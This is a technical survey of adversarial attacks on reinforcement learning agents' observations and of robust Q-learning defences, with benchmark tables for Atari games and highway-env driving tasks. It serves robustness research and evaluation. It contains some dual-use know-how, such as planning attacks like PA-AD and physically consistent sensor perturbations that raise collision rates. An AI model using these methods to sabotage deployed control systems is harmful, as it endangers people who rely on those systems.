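Suppose a car can take a slow exit worth 5 points or continue to a junction, where the correct turn is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Without an attack, the car continues and earns 10. An attack against the preferred action at every step makes it take the exit and earn 5. An attack towards the lowest-Q action does the same, because the exit has a lower Q-value than continuing. An attacker that plans ahead would leave the first decision alone and make the car take the wrong turn at the junction, so it would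 earn 0.

In the grid world of Qiaoben and colleagues, MAD and untargeted PGD fail to find the strongest attack. Sun and colleagues used similar small examples to prove that attacks that push the agent towards its worst action can also fail to find it. This holds even if each attack solves its own optimisation problem perfectly, so more steps or restarts won't help.

An alternative, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), splits the attack between a director and an actor. The director is a reinforcement learning agent that observes the true state and chooses a target action for the victim. The actor is a targeted gradient attack that searches for an allowed observation that triggers that action. The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so over many episodes it learns which actions lead to the lowest return for the victim. Against an Atari DQN, the director chooses among at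 most 18 actions, and the actor perturbs the 28,224 input values.

PA-AD would find the strongest attack if its director and actor were perfect. In practice, the director may not finish learning, and the actor may miss a perturbation that exists. The table shows the average returns of ordinary DQNs over 1,000 episodes. All the budgets are below half a grey level, so rounding pixels to whole grey levels would remove the perturbations.

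| Game | ε in grey levels | Clean | FGSM | MAD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.26 | 96 | 53 | 95 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 21 | −10 | 15 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.13 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.08 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.13 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 5,718 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.19 | 1,623 | 819 | 869 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.19 | 227 | 30 | 130 | 0 |

PA-AD lowered the agent's score the most in every game. Its actor used FGSM here, so the gap between the FGSM and PA-AD columns comes mainly from the choice of target action. Its lead was small in Freeway, and in Seaquest a per-step attack with momentum came within 33 points of it. Against the RADIAL agents in the earlier table, PA-AD's lead over the best per-step attack was large in RoadRunner (a score of 1,366 compared with 9,808) and small in BankHeist (397 compared with 460).

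A learned attack isn't necessarily strong. An earlier method, SA-RL, trains an attacker to output the perturbation directly. With the same amount of training as PA-AD, it was far weaker than FGSM, and the agents still scored 20 in Pong and 34 in Freeway. PA-AD's strength depends on its settings. In a search over 216 configurations on Walker2d, only about a fifth of its runs reduced the return from about 4,500 without an attack to below 2,000. A high score under PA-AD is therefore only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case score.

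### Timed attacks and the 2026 temporal attack

Some attacks choose when to perturb the observation. A strategically timed attack does so only when the agent rates its best action far above its worst. A critical-point attack predicts the next few states under several attack plans, estimates the damage from each and carries out the most damaging one. Both are designed to do harm with few perturbations, so they don't necessarily produce the lowest return. In tests by He and colleagues on DQNs in six Atari games, the strategically timed attack did less damage than FGSM in every game. In Chopper Command, for instance, the agent scored 1,181 points under the strategically timed attack and 401 under FGSM.

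Their own method, the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT), published in February 2026, learns from recorded attacks. They collected 40,000 episodes under four existing attacks and random noise, then trained a transformer to generate the next perturbation from recent states, actions and perturbations. The transformer uses history over several time spans, so each perturbation can build on earlier ones. It also estimates each perturbation's advantage, which is how much more it helps the attacker than a typical perturbation in that state, and favours those with a high advantage.

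Against ordinary DQNs, planning made little difference in half the games. AAT and FGSM left the agent with similar scores in Pong (−21.0 and −20.3), Chopper Command (409 and 401) and Seaquest (18 and 17). AAT did clearly more damage than FGSM in Breakout (7 and 34), Qbert (51 and 165) and Space Invaders (60 and 124), but FGSM also removed most of the return in these games. In Qbert, for example, the agent scored 17,891 without an attack.

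The difference was much larger for defended agents. A Pong DQN trained on attacked observations scored 17.9 without an attack, 16.1 under FGSM, −4.7 under PA-AD and −10.2 under AAT. A DQN trained with the penalty from the state-adversarial framework scored 18.9, 17.4, −1.4 and −8.2 in the same four conditions. An evaluator using only FGSM would have concluded that both defences worked.

He and colleagues include no attack labelled PGD or MAD, so these gaps don't isolate the benefit of planning. AAT's advantage might be smaller over a well-run PGD attack than over FGSM. Ali and colleagues used such a PGD attack to defeat a RADIAL agent that FGSM had barely harmed. AAT also depends on its training data. When trained only on episodes with random perturbations, it lowered the Seaquest DQN's return only from 2,385 to 2,326.

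### Where per-step attacks remain useful

Per-step attacks need no training, unlike PA-AD and AAT. Sun and colleagues trained a PA-AD attacker on 5 million frames for each ordinary DQN, and a new agent or budget requires another attacker. AAT generates a perturbation for Pong in 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 for FGSM in the same tests, but the attacker must first collect episodes and train a transformer.

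Per-step attacks are also easier to reproduce than learned attacks. Another team can repeat a PGD test from the agent's weights, the loss, the budget, the number and size of the steps, the starting point and the random seeds. The result of a learned attack also depends on how well its training went. For their robot tasks, Sun and colleagues trained 50 attackers and reported the result of the strongest.

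Per-step attacks take little compute, so they are a good first test. If ten steps of PGD reduce an agent's score to −21 in Pong, as they did with the ordinary DQN at 1/255, that is enough to show the agent is fragile. An agent that passes should be tested with several loss functions and restarts, then with PA-AD, unless certificates already cover every step.

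## Measuring robust Q-networks on Atari

Most papers on robust DQNs since 2020 have used the test that Zhang and colleagues ran on SA-DQN. The agents play Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. A 10-step untargeted PGD attack changes every observation by at most 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the paper reports average returns over 50 episodes with and without the attack.

The agents in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) choose an action every fourth frame and receive only that frame, not a stack of four. Their training starts from the network that Zhang and colleagues released, so that network must take a single frame too. An attack on these agents therefore controls only 7,056 inputs, and there is no choice between attacking the whole stack and attacking the newest frame.

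The ± figures in these papers don't all measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations. Oikarinen and colleagues, who average over 20 episodes, report standard errors, as do Li and colleagues. For one SA-DQN agent in RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues report ±7,551 and Li and colleagues report ±1,087 in their retest, although the spread between episodes is about the same. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs.

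### The 2020 baseline

PGD with a budget of one grey level reduced the ordinary DQN's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. Oikarinen and colleagues later measured a fall from 43,390 to 0 in RoadRunner.

The obvious defence is to attack the agent while it trains. Following Behzadan and Munir's method, Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training frames. The agent played worse and was no more robust. In Pong it scored 10 without an attack and still scored −21 with one. One likely reason is that the agent learns from the results of its own actions, so attacks during training also fill its memory with bad play.

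RS-DQN, a 2019 method by Fischer and colleagues, had been more successful. It trains a second network to imitate the Q-network's actions and makes that network robust. In BankHeist, RS-DQN kept 80% of its return under a weaker 4-step attack, and one version of SA-DQN kept 81% under the 10-step attack. These percentages mean little without the return each agent earned when it was not attacked, which was 239 points for RS-DQN and 1,245 for SA-DQN. Under attack, they scored 191 and 1,006.

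### Penalising a possible change of action

SA-DQN adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss. For each training observation s with greedy action a*, the penalty is

max{ max over x in B(s) of [ max_{a ≠ a*} Q(x, a) − Q(x, a*) ], −c }

The square bracket contains the margin loss from the PGD attack. Training reduces this loss until the greedy action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least a small constant c at every allowed observation. Beyond that point the penalty is flat, so it no longer affects training.

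Finding the worst observation exactly is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations. PGD may miss the worst observation and underestimate the penalty, while convex relaxation, which computes certified bounds on the network's outputs, can only overestimate it. In RoadRunner, the agent trained with PGD scored 20,402 under attack, and the agent trained with bounds scored 44,732 (or 44,678 under a fifty-step attack). In Freeway, training with bounds lowered the score without an attack to 30, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN.

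SA-DQN penalises a possible switch to an equally good action, even though that switch would do no harm. RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, mostly ignores such switches. It uses interval bounds to find the lowest and highest Q-value each action could have within the budget. If a is the action taken and D(y) is the amount by which its clean Q-value exceeds that of another action y (or zero if it doesn't), the added loss is

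Σ_y D(y) · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + ½D(y))

The second factor measures how far the two ranges overlap, plus a safety margin of half the clean gap. The first factor gives more weight to overlaps with much worse actions.

The three-action example from the discussion of certificates shows the effect. Action A has a clean value of 3.00 and could fall to 2.10. Action C has a clean value of 1.20 and could rise to 2.40, so it contributes 1.80 × (0.30 + 0.90) = 2.16 to the loss. Suppose a fourth action has a clean value of 2.90 and could rise to 3.80. Its range overlaps A's by 1.70, far more than C's does, but it contributes only 0.10 × (1.70 + 0.05) ≈ 0.18.

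The choice of one half for the margin matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues retrained RADIAL on RoadRunner with other values, its score without an attack fell from 46,224 to 14,678 with a margin of a quarter and to 3,992 with three quarters. The last agent played very poorly, but it also scored exactly 3,992 under every attack at every budget, which suggests that the attacks never changed its actions.

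### Learning what an attack would cost

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) introduced WocaR-DQN, which estimates the return the agent would earn under the strongest attack. The estimate follows the Bellman equation for a fixed agent under attack, which uses the worst action an attacker could force at the next state instead of the best action used in ordinary Q-learning. Certified bounds identify the actions an attacker could force, so training requires no attacks. WocaR combines this estimate with the usual training target.

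In the earlier example of a car that can take a slow exit or continue to a junction, SA-DQN and RADIAL would be used to make the decision at the junction harder to change. WocaR can also train the car to take the exit, which avoids the risk of a forced wrong turn.

The WocaR paper reports total training times of about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL and 18 for WocaR. It also reports that under PGD, WocaR matched the best earlier agents in Pong and Freeway and beat them in BankHeist and RoadRunner. Li and colleagues did not reproduce the lead over RADIAL. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, their WocaR agent scored 1,312 in BankHeist and 45,636 in RoadRunner, compared with 1,342 and 45,990 for RADIAL. However, they had to rebuild WocaR because its official code wraps the games differently, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

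BCL, a curriculum method that Wu and Vorobeychik proposed in 2022, changes the training schedule and can use an existing robust loss. It raises the perturbation budget in stages, trains several agents at each stage and starts the next stage from the best one. If an agent is already robust to a larger budget, BCL skips ahead. Other methods also raise the budget gradually, but in a single run. Li and colleagues, for example, increase it from 0 to 1/255 over 4 million steps, then hold it there for another 500,000. Selecting the best of several agents at each stage gives BCL an advantage over methods that train in a single run.

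### CAR-DQN and the largest error

Li and colleagues designed CAR-DQN after asking why ordinary DQNs are fragile. They argue that a small perturbation rarely changes which action is best. For example, a Pong frame with every pixel one grey level off still shows the ball in the same place. Assuming that no perturbation within the attack budget changes the best action, they prove that the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under the strongest attack.

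This assumption rules out a conflict between performing well without an attack and performing well under one, which Zhang and colleagues had shown can occur. In their three-state example, the attacker can make any state look like any other. The best policy without an attack has a value of 100, which drops to 0 under attack. Choosing between the two actions at random gives 50 in both cases.

On Atari, the assumption is plausible for perturbations of a few grey levels, because an attacker can hide only differences of up to 2ε per pixel, and moving a bright ball usually changes some pixels by much more. It is less secure at budgets of 0.1 or 0.15. Li and colleagues also argue more generally that exceptions are rare, suggesting that their share shrinks like ε^d, where d is the number of inputs. This looks too optimistic, because in a continuous state space, surfaces separate the regions with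 different best actions, and the share of states within ε of a surface shrinks only in proportion to ε.

If the best policy is already robust, the fragility must come from errors in the learned Q-values. Ordinary training reduces the average Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, but this average can be small even when a few states have large errors. For example, if states lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the agent chooses wrong actions in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide, it errs in only 0.5% of states. But the intervals are 0.02 apart, so an attacker who can shift the observed state by up to 0.01 can reach one from almost anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the average error is, and that in the same problem a small enough maximum error prevents it.

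CAR-DQN therefore trains on an approximation of the largest error. For a batch of past transitions, its loss is

Σ_i α_i · max over x in B(s_i) of | r_i + γ max_a′ Q̄(s′_i, a′) − Q(x, a_i) |

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network that supplies the targets. The weight α_i is proportional to exp(error_i / λ), so transitions with larger worst-case errors count for more. With λ = 1 and errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are about 17%, 22% and 61%. Unlike SA-DQN's penalty, this loss never treats the current greedy action as the correct one.

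Varying λ on RoadRunner helps show which part of the loss matters. With λ = 1, the agent scored 48,230 under PGD. Using only the largest error in each batch reduced this to 24,540, because the agent learned from too few transitions. Weighting all transitions equally gave 36,760, and training on the ordinary average error gave 0. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from searching for the worst observation near each state, and a smaller part from giving extra weight to the worst states.

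### Scores under PGD

Each cell in the table gives the clean return, then the return under PGD. The first five rows come from Zhang and colleagues, except for the DQN's RoadRunner scores, which come from Oikarinen and colleagues, as do the RADIAL rows. The CAR-DQN rows and the replicated WocaR rows come from Li and colleagues, who describe their attack as lowering the probability of the greedy action, p(a*). "PGD" or "bounds" after an agent's name is the method used to search for the worst observation during training.

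| Agent | ε | Steps | Loss | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1/255 | 10 | Untargeted | 21 → −21 | 34.0 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 | 43,390 → 0 |
| DQN, half of frames attacked | 1/255 | 10 | Untargeted | 10.1 → −21 | 25.4 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
| RS-DQN | 1/255 | 4 | Not given | 19.7 → 18.1 | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 | 12,107 → 5,753 |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | 1/255 | 10 | Untargeted | 21 → 21 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 34,032 → 20,402 |
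| SA-DQN (bounds) | 1/255 | 10 | Untargeted | 21 → 21 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 44,638 → 44,732 |
| RADIAL | 1/255 | 10 | Untargeted | 21 → 21 | 33.2 → 33.4 | 1,350 → 1,350 | 44,495 → 44,445 |
| RADIAL | 3/255 | 10 | Untargeted | 21 → 21 | 33.2 → 33.4 | 1,350 → 1,348 | 44,495 → 39,560 |
| RADIAL | 5/255 | 10 | Untargeted | 21 → 21 | 33.2 → 29.1 | 1,350 → 1,183 | 44,495 → 23,820 |
| WocaR (replicated) | 1/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → 21 | 30.8 → 31.0 | 1,315 → 1,312 | 43,686 → 45,636 |
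| WocaR (replicated) | 3/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → 20.5 | 30.8 → 30.6 | 1,315 → 1,323 | 43,686 → 19,386 |
| WocaR (replicated) | 5/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → 20.6 | 30.8 → 29.0 | 1,315 → 1,094 | 43,686 → 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN (PGD) | 1/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → 21 | 34.0 → 33.7 | 1,307 → 1,243 | 49,700 → 43,286 |
| CAR-DQN (PGD) | 3/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → 16.8 | 34.0 → 25.8 | 1,307 → 908 | 49,700 → 25,740 |
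| CAR-DQN (PGD) | 5/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → −21 | 34.0 → 3.8 | 1,307 → 83 | 49,700 → 2,574 |
| CAR-DQN (bounds) | 1/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → 21 | 33.2 → 33.2 | 1,350 → 1,348 | 49,398 → 49,456 |
| CAR-DQN (bounds) | 3/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → 21 | 33.2 → 32.3 | 1,350 → 1,332 | 49,398 → 28,588 |
| CAR-DQN (bounds) | 5/255 | 10 | Lower p(a*) | 21 → 21 | 33.2 → 27.6 | 1,350 → 1,191 | 49,398 → 15,592 |

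At an attack budget of 1/255, agents trained with bounds lose almost no return, so they differ mainly in clean return. CAR-DQN does best in RoadRunner, where it outperforms the others with or without an attack. Agents trained with PGD are weaker, especially at larger budgets. PGD may miss the worst observations during training, so the agent never learns to handle them.

Li and colleagues also ran MinBest, an attack they trace to Huang and colleagues, which likewise lowers the probability of the greedy action. At 5/255 in Pong, their RADIAL agent scored 21 under PGD but only 4.9 under MinBest, while CAR-DQN trained with bounds scored 21 under both. But PGD was the stronger attack in BankHeist at the same budget, where the CAR-DQN agent trained with PGD scored 83 under PGD and 819 under MinBest. Reporting only one attack would have hidden a serious weakness in one of these agents.

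### Training at larger budgets

All the robust agents in the table trained at 1/255. RADIAL holds up better than CAR-DQN at 3/255 and 5/255 in RoadRunner, which Li and colleagues attribute to its safety margin and loose bounds. Both make RADIAL's constraint stricter than the training budget requires. They then trained both methods at the larger budgets and measured these RoadRunner returns under PGD:

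| Agent | Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN | 1/255 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| RADIAL | 3/255 | 34,656 | 35,094 | 35,082 | 32,770 |
| CAR-DQN | 3/255 | 47,348 | 46,284 | 43,578 | 27,060 |
| RADIAL | 5/255 | 35,160 | 36,158 | 36,732 | 34,826 |
| CAR-DQN | 5/255 | 42,545 | 43,230 | 37,845 | 39,235 |

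CAR-DQN leads in all three cases where the test budget equals the training budget, by between 3,466 and 8,496 points, but RADIAL leads each time the attack is stronger than the agent trained for. CAR-DQN therefore looks like the better choice when the limit on sensor error is known. RADIAL offers more protection if that limit might be wrong, but its clean return is lower.

### Newer work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extended the method to PPO and simulated robots, while still testing CAR-DQN on Atari. They also replaced the consistency assumption, which restricted the game, with one that restricts the attacker. The new theory covers only perturbed observations that have the same best action as the true state. A real attacker has no reason to respect this limit, but Li, Zhang and colleagues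 argue that the excluded cases are negligible in complex tasks.

Some newer work on defending Q-learning has moved away from Atari. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies agents that defend themselves at test time. Each agent keeps a set of possible true states that are consistent with its observations so far, and takes the action whose lowest Q-value over that set is highest. Sun and Zheng tested an earlier version on Atari, but the 2026 experiments use two grid worlds and CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

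They tested whether the protection comes from training or from this cautious rule. In all three tasks, most of it came from the rule. Agents that trained on attacked observations but learned and acted greedily did about as well under attack as standard Q-learning, which fits the failure of simple adversarial training on Atari. But the rule is hard to apply to images. In CartPole, the agent checks two values for each of four inputs, which gives 16 candidate states. The same grid for 7,056 pixels would have 2^7056 candidates, so an Atari agent needs a learned model of which states are plausible.

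### What each game can show

Every SA-DQN, RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN agent in the table reaches the maximum score in Pong at a budget of 1/255, so Pong scores at that budget can be used to identify failed defences but not to rank successful ones.

Freeway has a narrow range of scores and may reward agents that ignore the screen. Several quite different agents score close to 22, including an alternative version of RADIAL with every action certified and a DQN trained on squared error, which scored 21.8 without an attack and 21.7 under PGD. These agents may be holding the "up" action. Such a policy still gets the chicken across the road fairly often, and no attack on the observations can change it.

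BankHeist separates methods better because its scores vary little between episodes. At 1/255, CAR-DQN scored 1,348 and WocaR 1,312, with standard errors of about 4 and 6, so the 36-point gap is much larger than the noise. RoadRunner scores are noisier, with standard errors around 1,000, but the gaps between methods are far larger. At 5/255, Li and colleagues measured 3,074 for SA-DQN with bounds, 6,538 for WocaR, 15,592 for CAR-DQN and 23,248 for RADIAL. In BankHeist, the same four agents all scored between 1,030 and 1,191.

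The four games are a small, non-random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers picked them because they are easy for Q-learning agents. A method could perform well on all four and still perform poorly in a game that an ordinary DQN barely learns.

### Other small changes to the picture

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that resistance to worst-case noise is too narrow a definition of robustness, and that training for it can make agents weaker in other ways. She altered Atari frames by changing their brightness and contrast, blurring them, rotating them, shifting them, tilting their perspective, or adding compression artefacts. None of these changes requires access to the network. Rotating the frames by 1.4 degrees reduced an ordinary agent's BankHeist score to 2, and shifting them by one pixel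 in each direction reduced it to 13.

The direct comparison with robust agents is less clear than her conclusion suggests. She applied the same six changes to SA-DQN, RADIAL and ordinary agents in BankHeist and Pong, and most of them ruined every agent's score. The largest difference favoured SA-DQN, a robustly trained agent. Blurring in BankHeist lowered its score by 0.3% of the maximum possible drop, compared with 98% for both RADIAL and the ordinary agent.

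Her stronger evidence comes from varying the size of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness almost completely destroyed the adversarially trained agent's score but barely affected the ordinary agent's. If these are grey levels, as their size suggests, the changes are about 3 to 20 times the usual training budget. Certificates and training at 1/255 cover a uniform brightness change of one level, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, but not a change of 10. The result still matters in practice, since a change in lighting is more likely than an attacker with the network's weights.

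Korkmaz's explanation is based on spatial frequency. Adversarial noise mostly adds fine detail, while brightness changes affect the whole picture evenly, so training against adversarial noise could leave an agent more exposed to brightness changes. This is plausible for agents trained with PGD, but less so for agents trained with bounds, which cover both fine and broad changes within the budget.

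Korkmaz's earlier paper, which introduced the idea of adversarial features shared between games, tested SA-DQN differently. She computed one perturbation from a single frame of an ordinary agent's game and added it to every frame that an SA-DQN agent saw. The SA-DQN agent lost all of its possible score in Pong, 76% in BankHeist and 40% in RoadRunner, while random noise of the same size lowered the score by at most 6%. She limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, not its largest pixel change, so these results don't contradict SA-DQN's scores under a pixel limit of 1/255. But they show that an attacker who exceeds the pixel limit may not need the defended agent's weights.

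*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the 2023 results more broadly, as showing that certified adversarial training limits an agent's ability to generalise. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) proposes detecting adversarial perturbations as an alternative to training against them. But altered pictures of a familiar game test only one kind of generalisation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested PPO agents on new levels of three ProcGen games, which generate their levels automatically. Without an attack, RADIAL and ordinary agents both scored 26.1 in FruitBot and 6.7 in CoinRun, while in Jumper RADIAL agents scored 3.9 and ordinary agents 4.2. Robust training made little difference to scores on these new levels, though DQNs might behave differently.

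Oikarinen and colleagues had accepted the narrower point before Korkmaz's 2023 paper. They call RADIAL's restriction to ℓp-bounded noise an important limitation and warn that terms such as "certified defense" may mislead non-experts. They also suggest extending the method to rotations and brightness changes, which existing techniques can certify. Venkatesh and colleagues likewise exclude changes in a picture's meaning from their threat model if those changes exceed the budget. The two sides therefore disagree less about the measurements than about whether "robust" is the right word.

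Evaluators can test for Korkmaz's effect by adding brightness changes, one-pixel shifts and small rotations to a PGD test. These changes need no gradients, so they require only some extra episodes. Evaluators should also test an ordinary DQN on the same changes, because otherwise they can't tell whether robust training made the agent weaker.

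## Measuring Q-networks on highway driving tasks

The attacks used on Atari agents run on highway-env with few code changes, but the scores must be interpreted differently. The inputs are a few physical quantities instead of pixels, an episode of highway-v0 lasts at most 40 decisions, and one collision ends it.

### What the return leaves out

Most highway-env tasks rescale the reward to run from 0 to 1. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains that the simulator forbids negative rewards because they could teach an agent to crash early and end the episode. In highway-v0, Farama Foundation's code adds the speed, lane and collision terms, weighted as in highway-fast, and converts the total r to

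reward = (r + 1) / 1.5

A car that stays on the road and doesn't crash therefore earns a reward of at least 0.67 per decision, even if it otherwise drives badly. Over 40 decisions, a car that never exceeds 20 m/s earns 26.7 in the left lane and 29.3 in the right lane, out of a maximum of 40.

Driving faster can raise this return even when the agent crashes more often. Suppose an agent always drives at 20 m/s in a randomly chosen lane, never crashes, and averages a return of 28.0. An attack then makes it drive at 30 m/s, and 40% of its episodes end in a crash at the 20th decision. Its average return rises to 30.7, so a table of returns would show the attack improving the agent by 10%.

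Evaluators should report the collision rate, meaning the share of episodes that end in a crash, alongside the return. They should also report average speed or completion time, because an attack can slow vehicles without changing the collision rate much. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trained an attacker to distort what merging vehicles observe of each other. The collision rate changed only marginally, but the vehicles took significantly longer to finish.

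### Keeping the altered table physically possible

An attack that changes each table entry separately can break the row order and cause sudden jumps, as described earlier. It can also make two cars overlap or put a car off the road.

Farama's code clips genuine observations to between −1 and 1 but declares infinite limits for the observation table. An attack library that takes its limits from the simulator therefore won't clip the perturbed observations, so the evaluator has to set the limits by hand.

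The attack can also work directly in physical units, with separate budgets in metres and metres per second. The code adds the errors to the true values, then sorts, scales and clips the table as the simulator would. If a feature's range is ±R, dividing the gradient with respect to the table entry by R gives the gradient with respect to the physical error, so PGD needs little extra work.

Position and speed errors should also agree over time. If e is the error in a neighbour's position, v the error in its speed and Δt the time between decisions, a consistent attack satisfies

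e_t = e_{t−1} + v_t · Δt

The attacker then chooses only v_t, and the position error follows from it. If the position error is limited to 10 m and the velocity error to 4 m/s, with one decision per second, the attacker needs five decisions instead of one to move a car's apparent position from 10 m behind its true position to 10 m ahead. The attacker in the merging study produced consistent errors like these when it made a vehicle appear both farther forward and faster than it was.

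After these steps, the evaluator can reject any table in which cars overlap or leave the road, then use the most damaging valid table from the search. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, similarly counts a collision as a failure only if the events leading to it satisfy validity constraints. Its adversary is another car rather than a corrupted sensor, but the same reasoning applies.

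The unconstrained attack is also worth running because it is a harder test of the network. Every feasible table also lies in the unconstrained set, so the true worst case under the constraints can be no worse than the one without them. The constrained score is closer to what a faulty or compromised sensor could cause.

### The RoAd-RL benchmark

The broadest test of a driving DQN with PGD is RoAd-RL, which Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026. They trained agents on LunarLander and highway-v0 with DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions such as steering angles. They attacked each agent with FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the two most influential inputs at each iteration.

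The experiments used the budget sweep described earlier, from 0 to 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each budget. Six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence) gave 192 configurations and 115,200 episodes. Each score describes one trained network, because the seeds vary the episodes and not the training.

If R(ε) is the mean return at budget ε and R_clean the return without an attack or a defence, their normalised area under the curve is

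AUC = (area under R(ε) from 0 to 0.05) / (0.05 · R_clean)

Suppose an agent earns 28 without an attack, and 28, 27, 24 and 14 at the four nonzero budgets. Joining the points with straight lines gives four areas:

| Budget interval | Mean return | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.005 | 28 | 0.005 | 0.1400 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 27.5 | 0.005 | 0.1375 |
| 0.01 to 0.025 | 25.5 | 0.015 | 0.3825 |
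| 0.025 to 0.05 | 19 | 0.025 | 0.4750 |

Dividing the total of 1.135 by the clean area, 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, gives a normalised area of 0.81. The agent lost half its return at the largest budget, but that point has only a quarter of the weight.

These are the published scores without a defence, along with each agent's best average return over 200 training episodes:

| Task | Agent | Training return | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
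|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| highway-v0 | DQN | 19.1 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| highway-v0 | PPO | 28.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| highway-v0 | SAC | 163.5 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

Some defences did more harm than the attacks. One replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean, and it cut the highway SAC agent's score under FGSM from 1.002 to 0.153. Mohan and colleagues recommend temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations. It raised the LunarLander SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752 but roughly halved the highway SAC agent's score.

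### Does highway-v0 resist attack?

Mohan and colleagues conclude that highway-v0 "remains largely robust to attacks". The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but agents that barely use their observations could also produce them.

The PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including the defence that ruined SAC's performance. Its training return of 28.1 is almost exactly the 28.0 that a car earns by driving at 20 m/s in a random lane without crashing. An agent that had learned to choose "slower" at every decision would produce both numbers, and no change to its observations could affect it. Mohan and colleagues warn that the LunarLander PPO agent's scores above 1 are not genuine robustness because that agent was weak to begin with, and the same caution applies here.

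The DQN's training return of 19.1 is lower still. Under the default rewards, an agent that never crashed would earn at least 26.7, so at least 28% of the episodes in that average must have ended in a crash. Some of these crashes may come from the random actions a DQN takes to explore during training, and the finished agent may drive better. But an attack can't lower an agent's return as much if the agent already crashes often without one.

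These inferences assume the default settings, which can't have applied to every agent. Under those settings, an agent can earn at most 40 in an episode of forty decisions, but the SAC agent earned 163.5. It must have had longer episodes, more frequent decisions or a different reward.

The defence results also suggest that the DQN did not need to see the current traffic to score well. Feature squeezing rounds each input to one of 16 levels. If those levels span −1 to 1, the rounding error can reach 0.067, which is more than the largest attack budget, but the DQN still scored 0.933 under FGSM with this defence. With the defence that substitutes old observations, it scored 0.979 under all three attacks.

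Small budgets are a less convincing explanation for the DQN, because an error of 10 m in the position of a nearby car should matter to an agent that reacts to traffic. However, the DQN's 0.969 under FGSM is an average over budgets, which can hide a larger loss at the largest budget. If the DQN lost nothing at the smaller budgets, it would have lost about 12% at 0.05. The budget was small for SAC, because RoAd-RL limits attacks on continuous-action agents by the ℓ2 norm. A budget of 0.05 spread evenly over 25 inputs changes each by only 0.01.

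PGD's step size of ε/K could explain why it was weaker than FGSM, but not why FGSM had so little effect. The published scores also don't include collision rates, although the library has a category for safety metrics, so they can't rule out a rise in crashes. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that highway-v0 is a robust task.

### A highway DQN that FGSM did break

The same research group had reported a very different result a year earlier. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN on the highway task for 6,000 episodes and attacked it with FGSM. They measured 100 episodes per condition and also ran the test on the merge task.

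| Condition | Highway return | Highway collision rate | Merge return | Merge collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, autoencoder defence | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, ensemble defence | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct clean observations, halved the highway collision rate but raised the return by only about one point, so the return alone does not reflect most of its effect.

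FGSM removed 81% of the highway return here, compared with 3% of the area in RoAd-RL. The paper doesn't state ε, so a larger perturbation budget may explain the gap. The attacked agent was also a better driver, so its return had further to fall.

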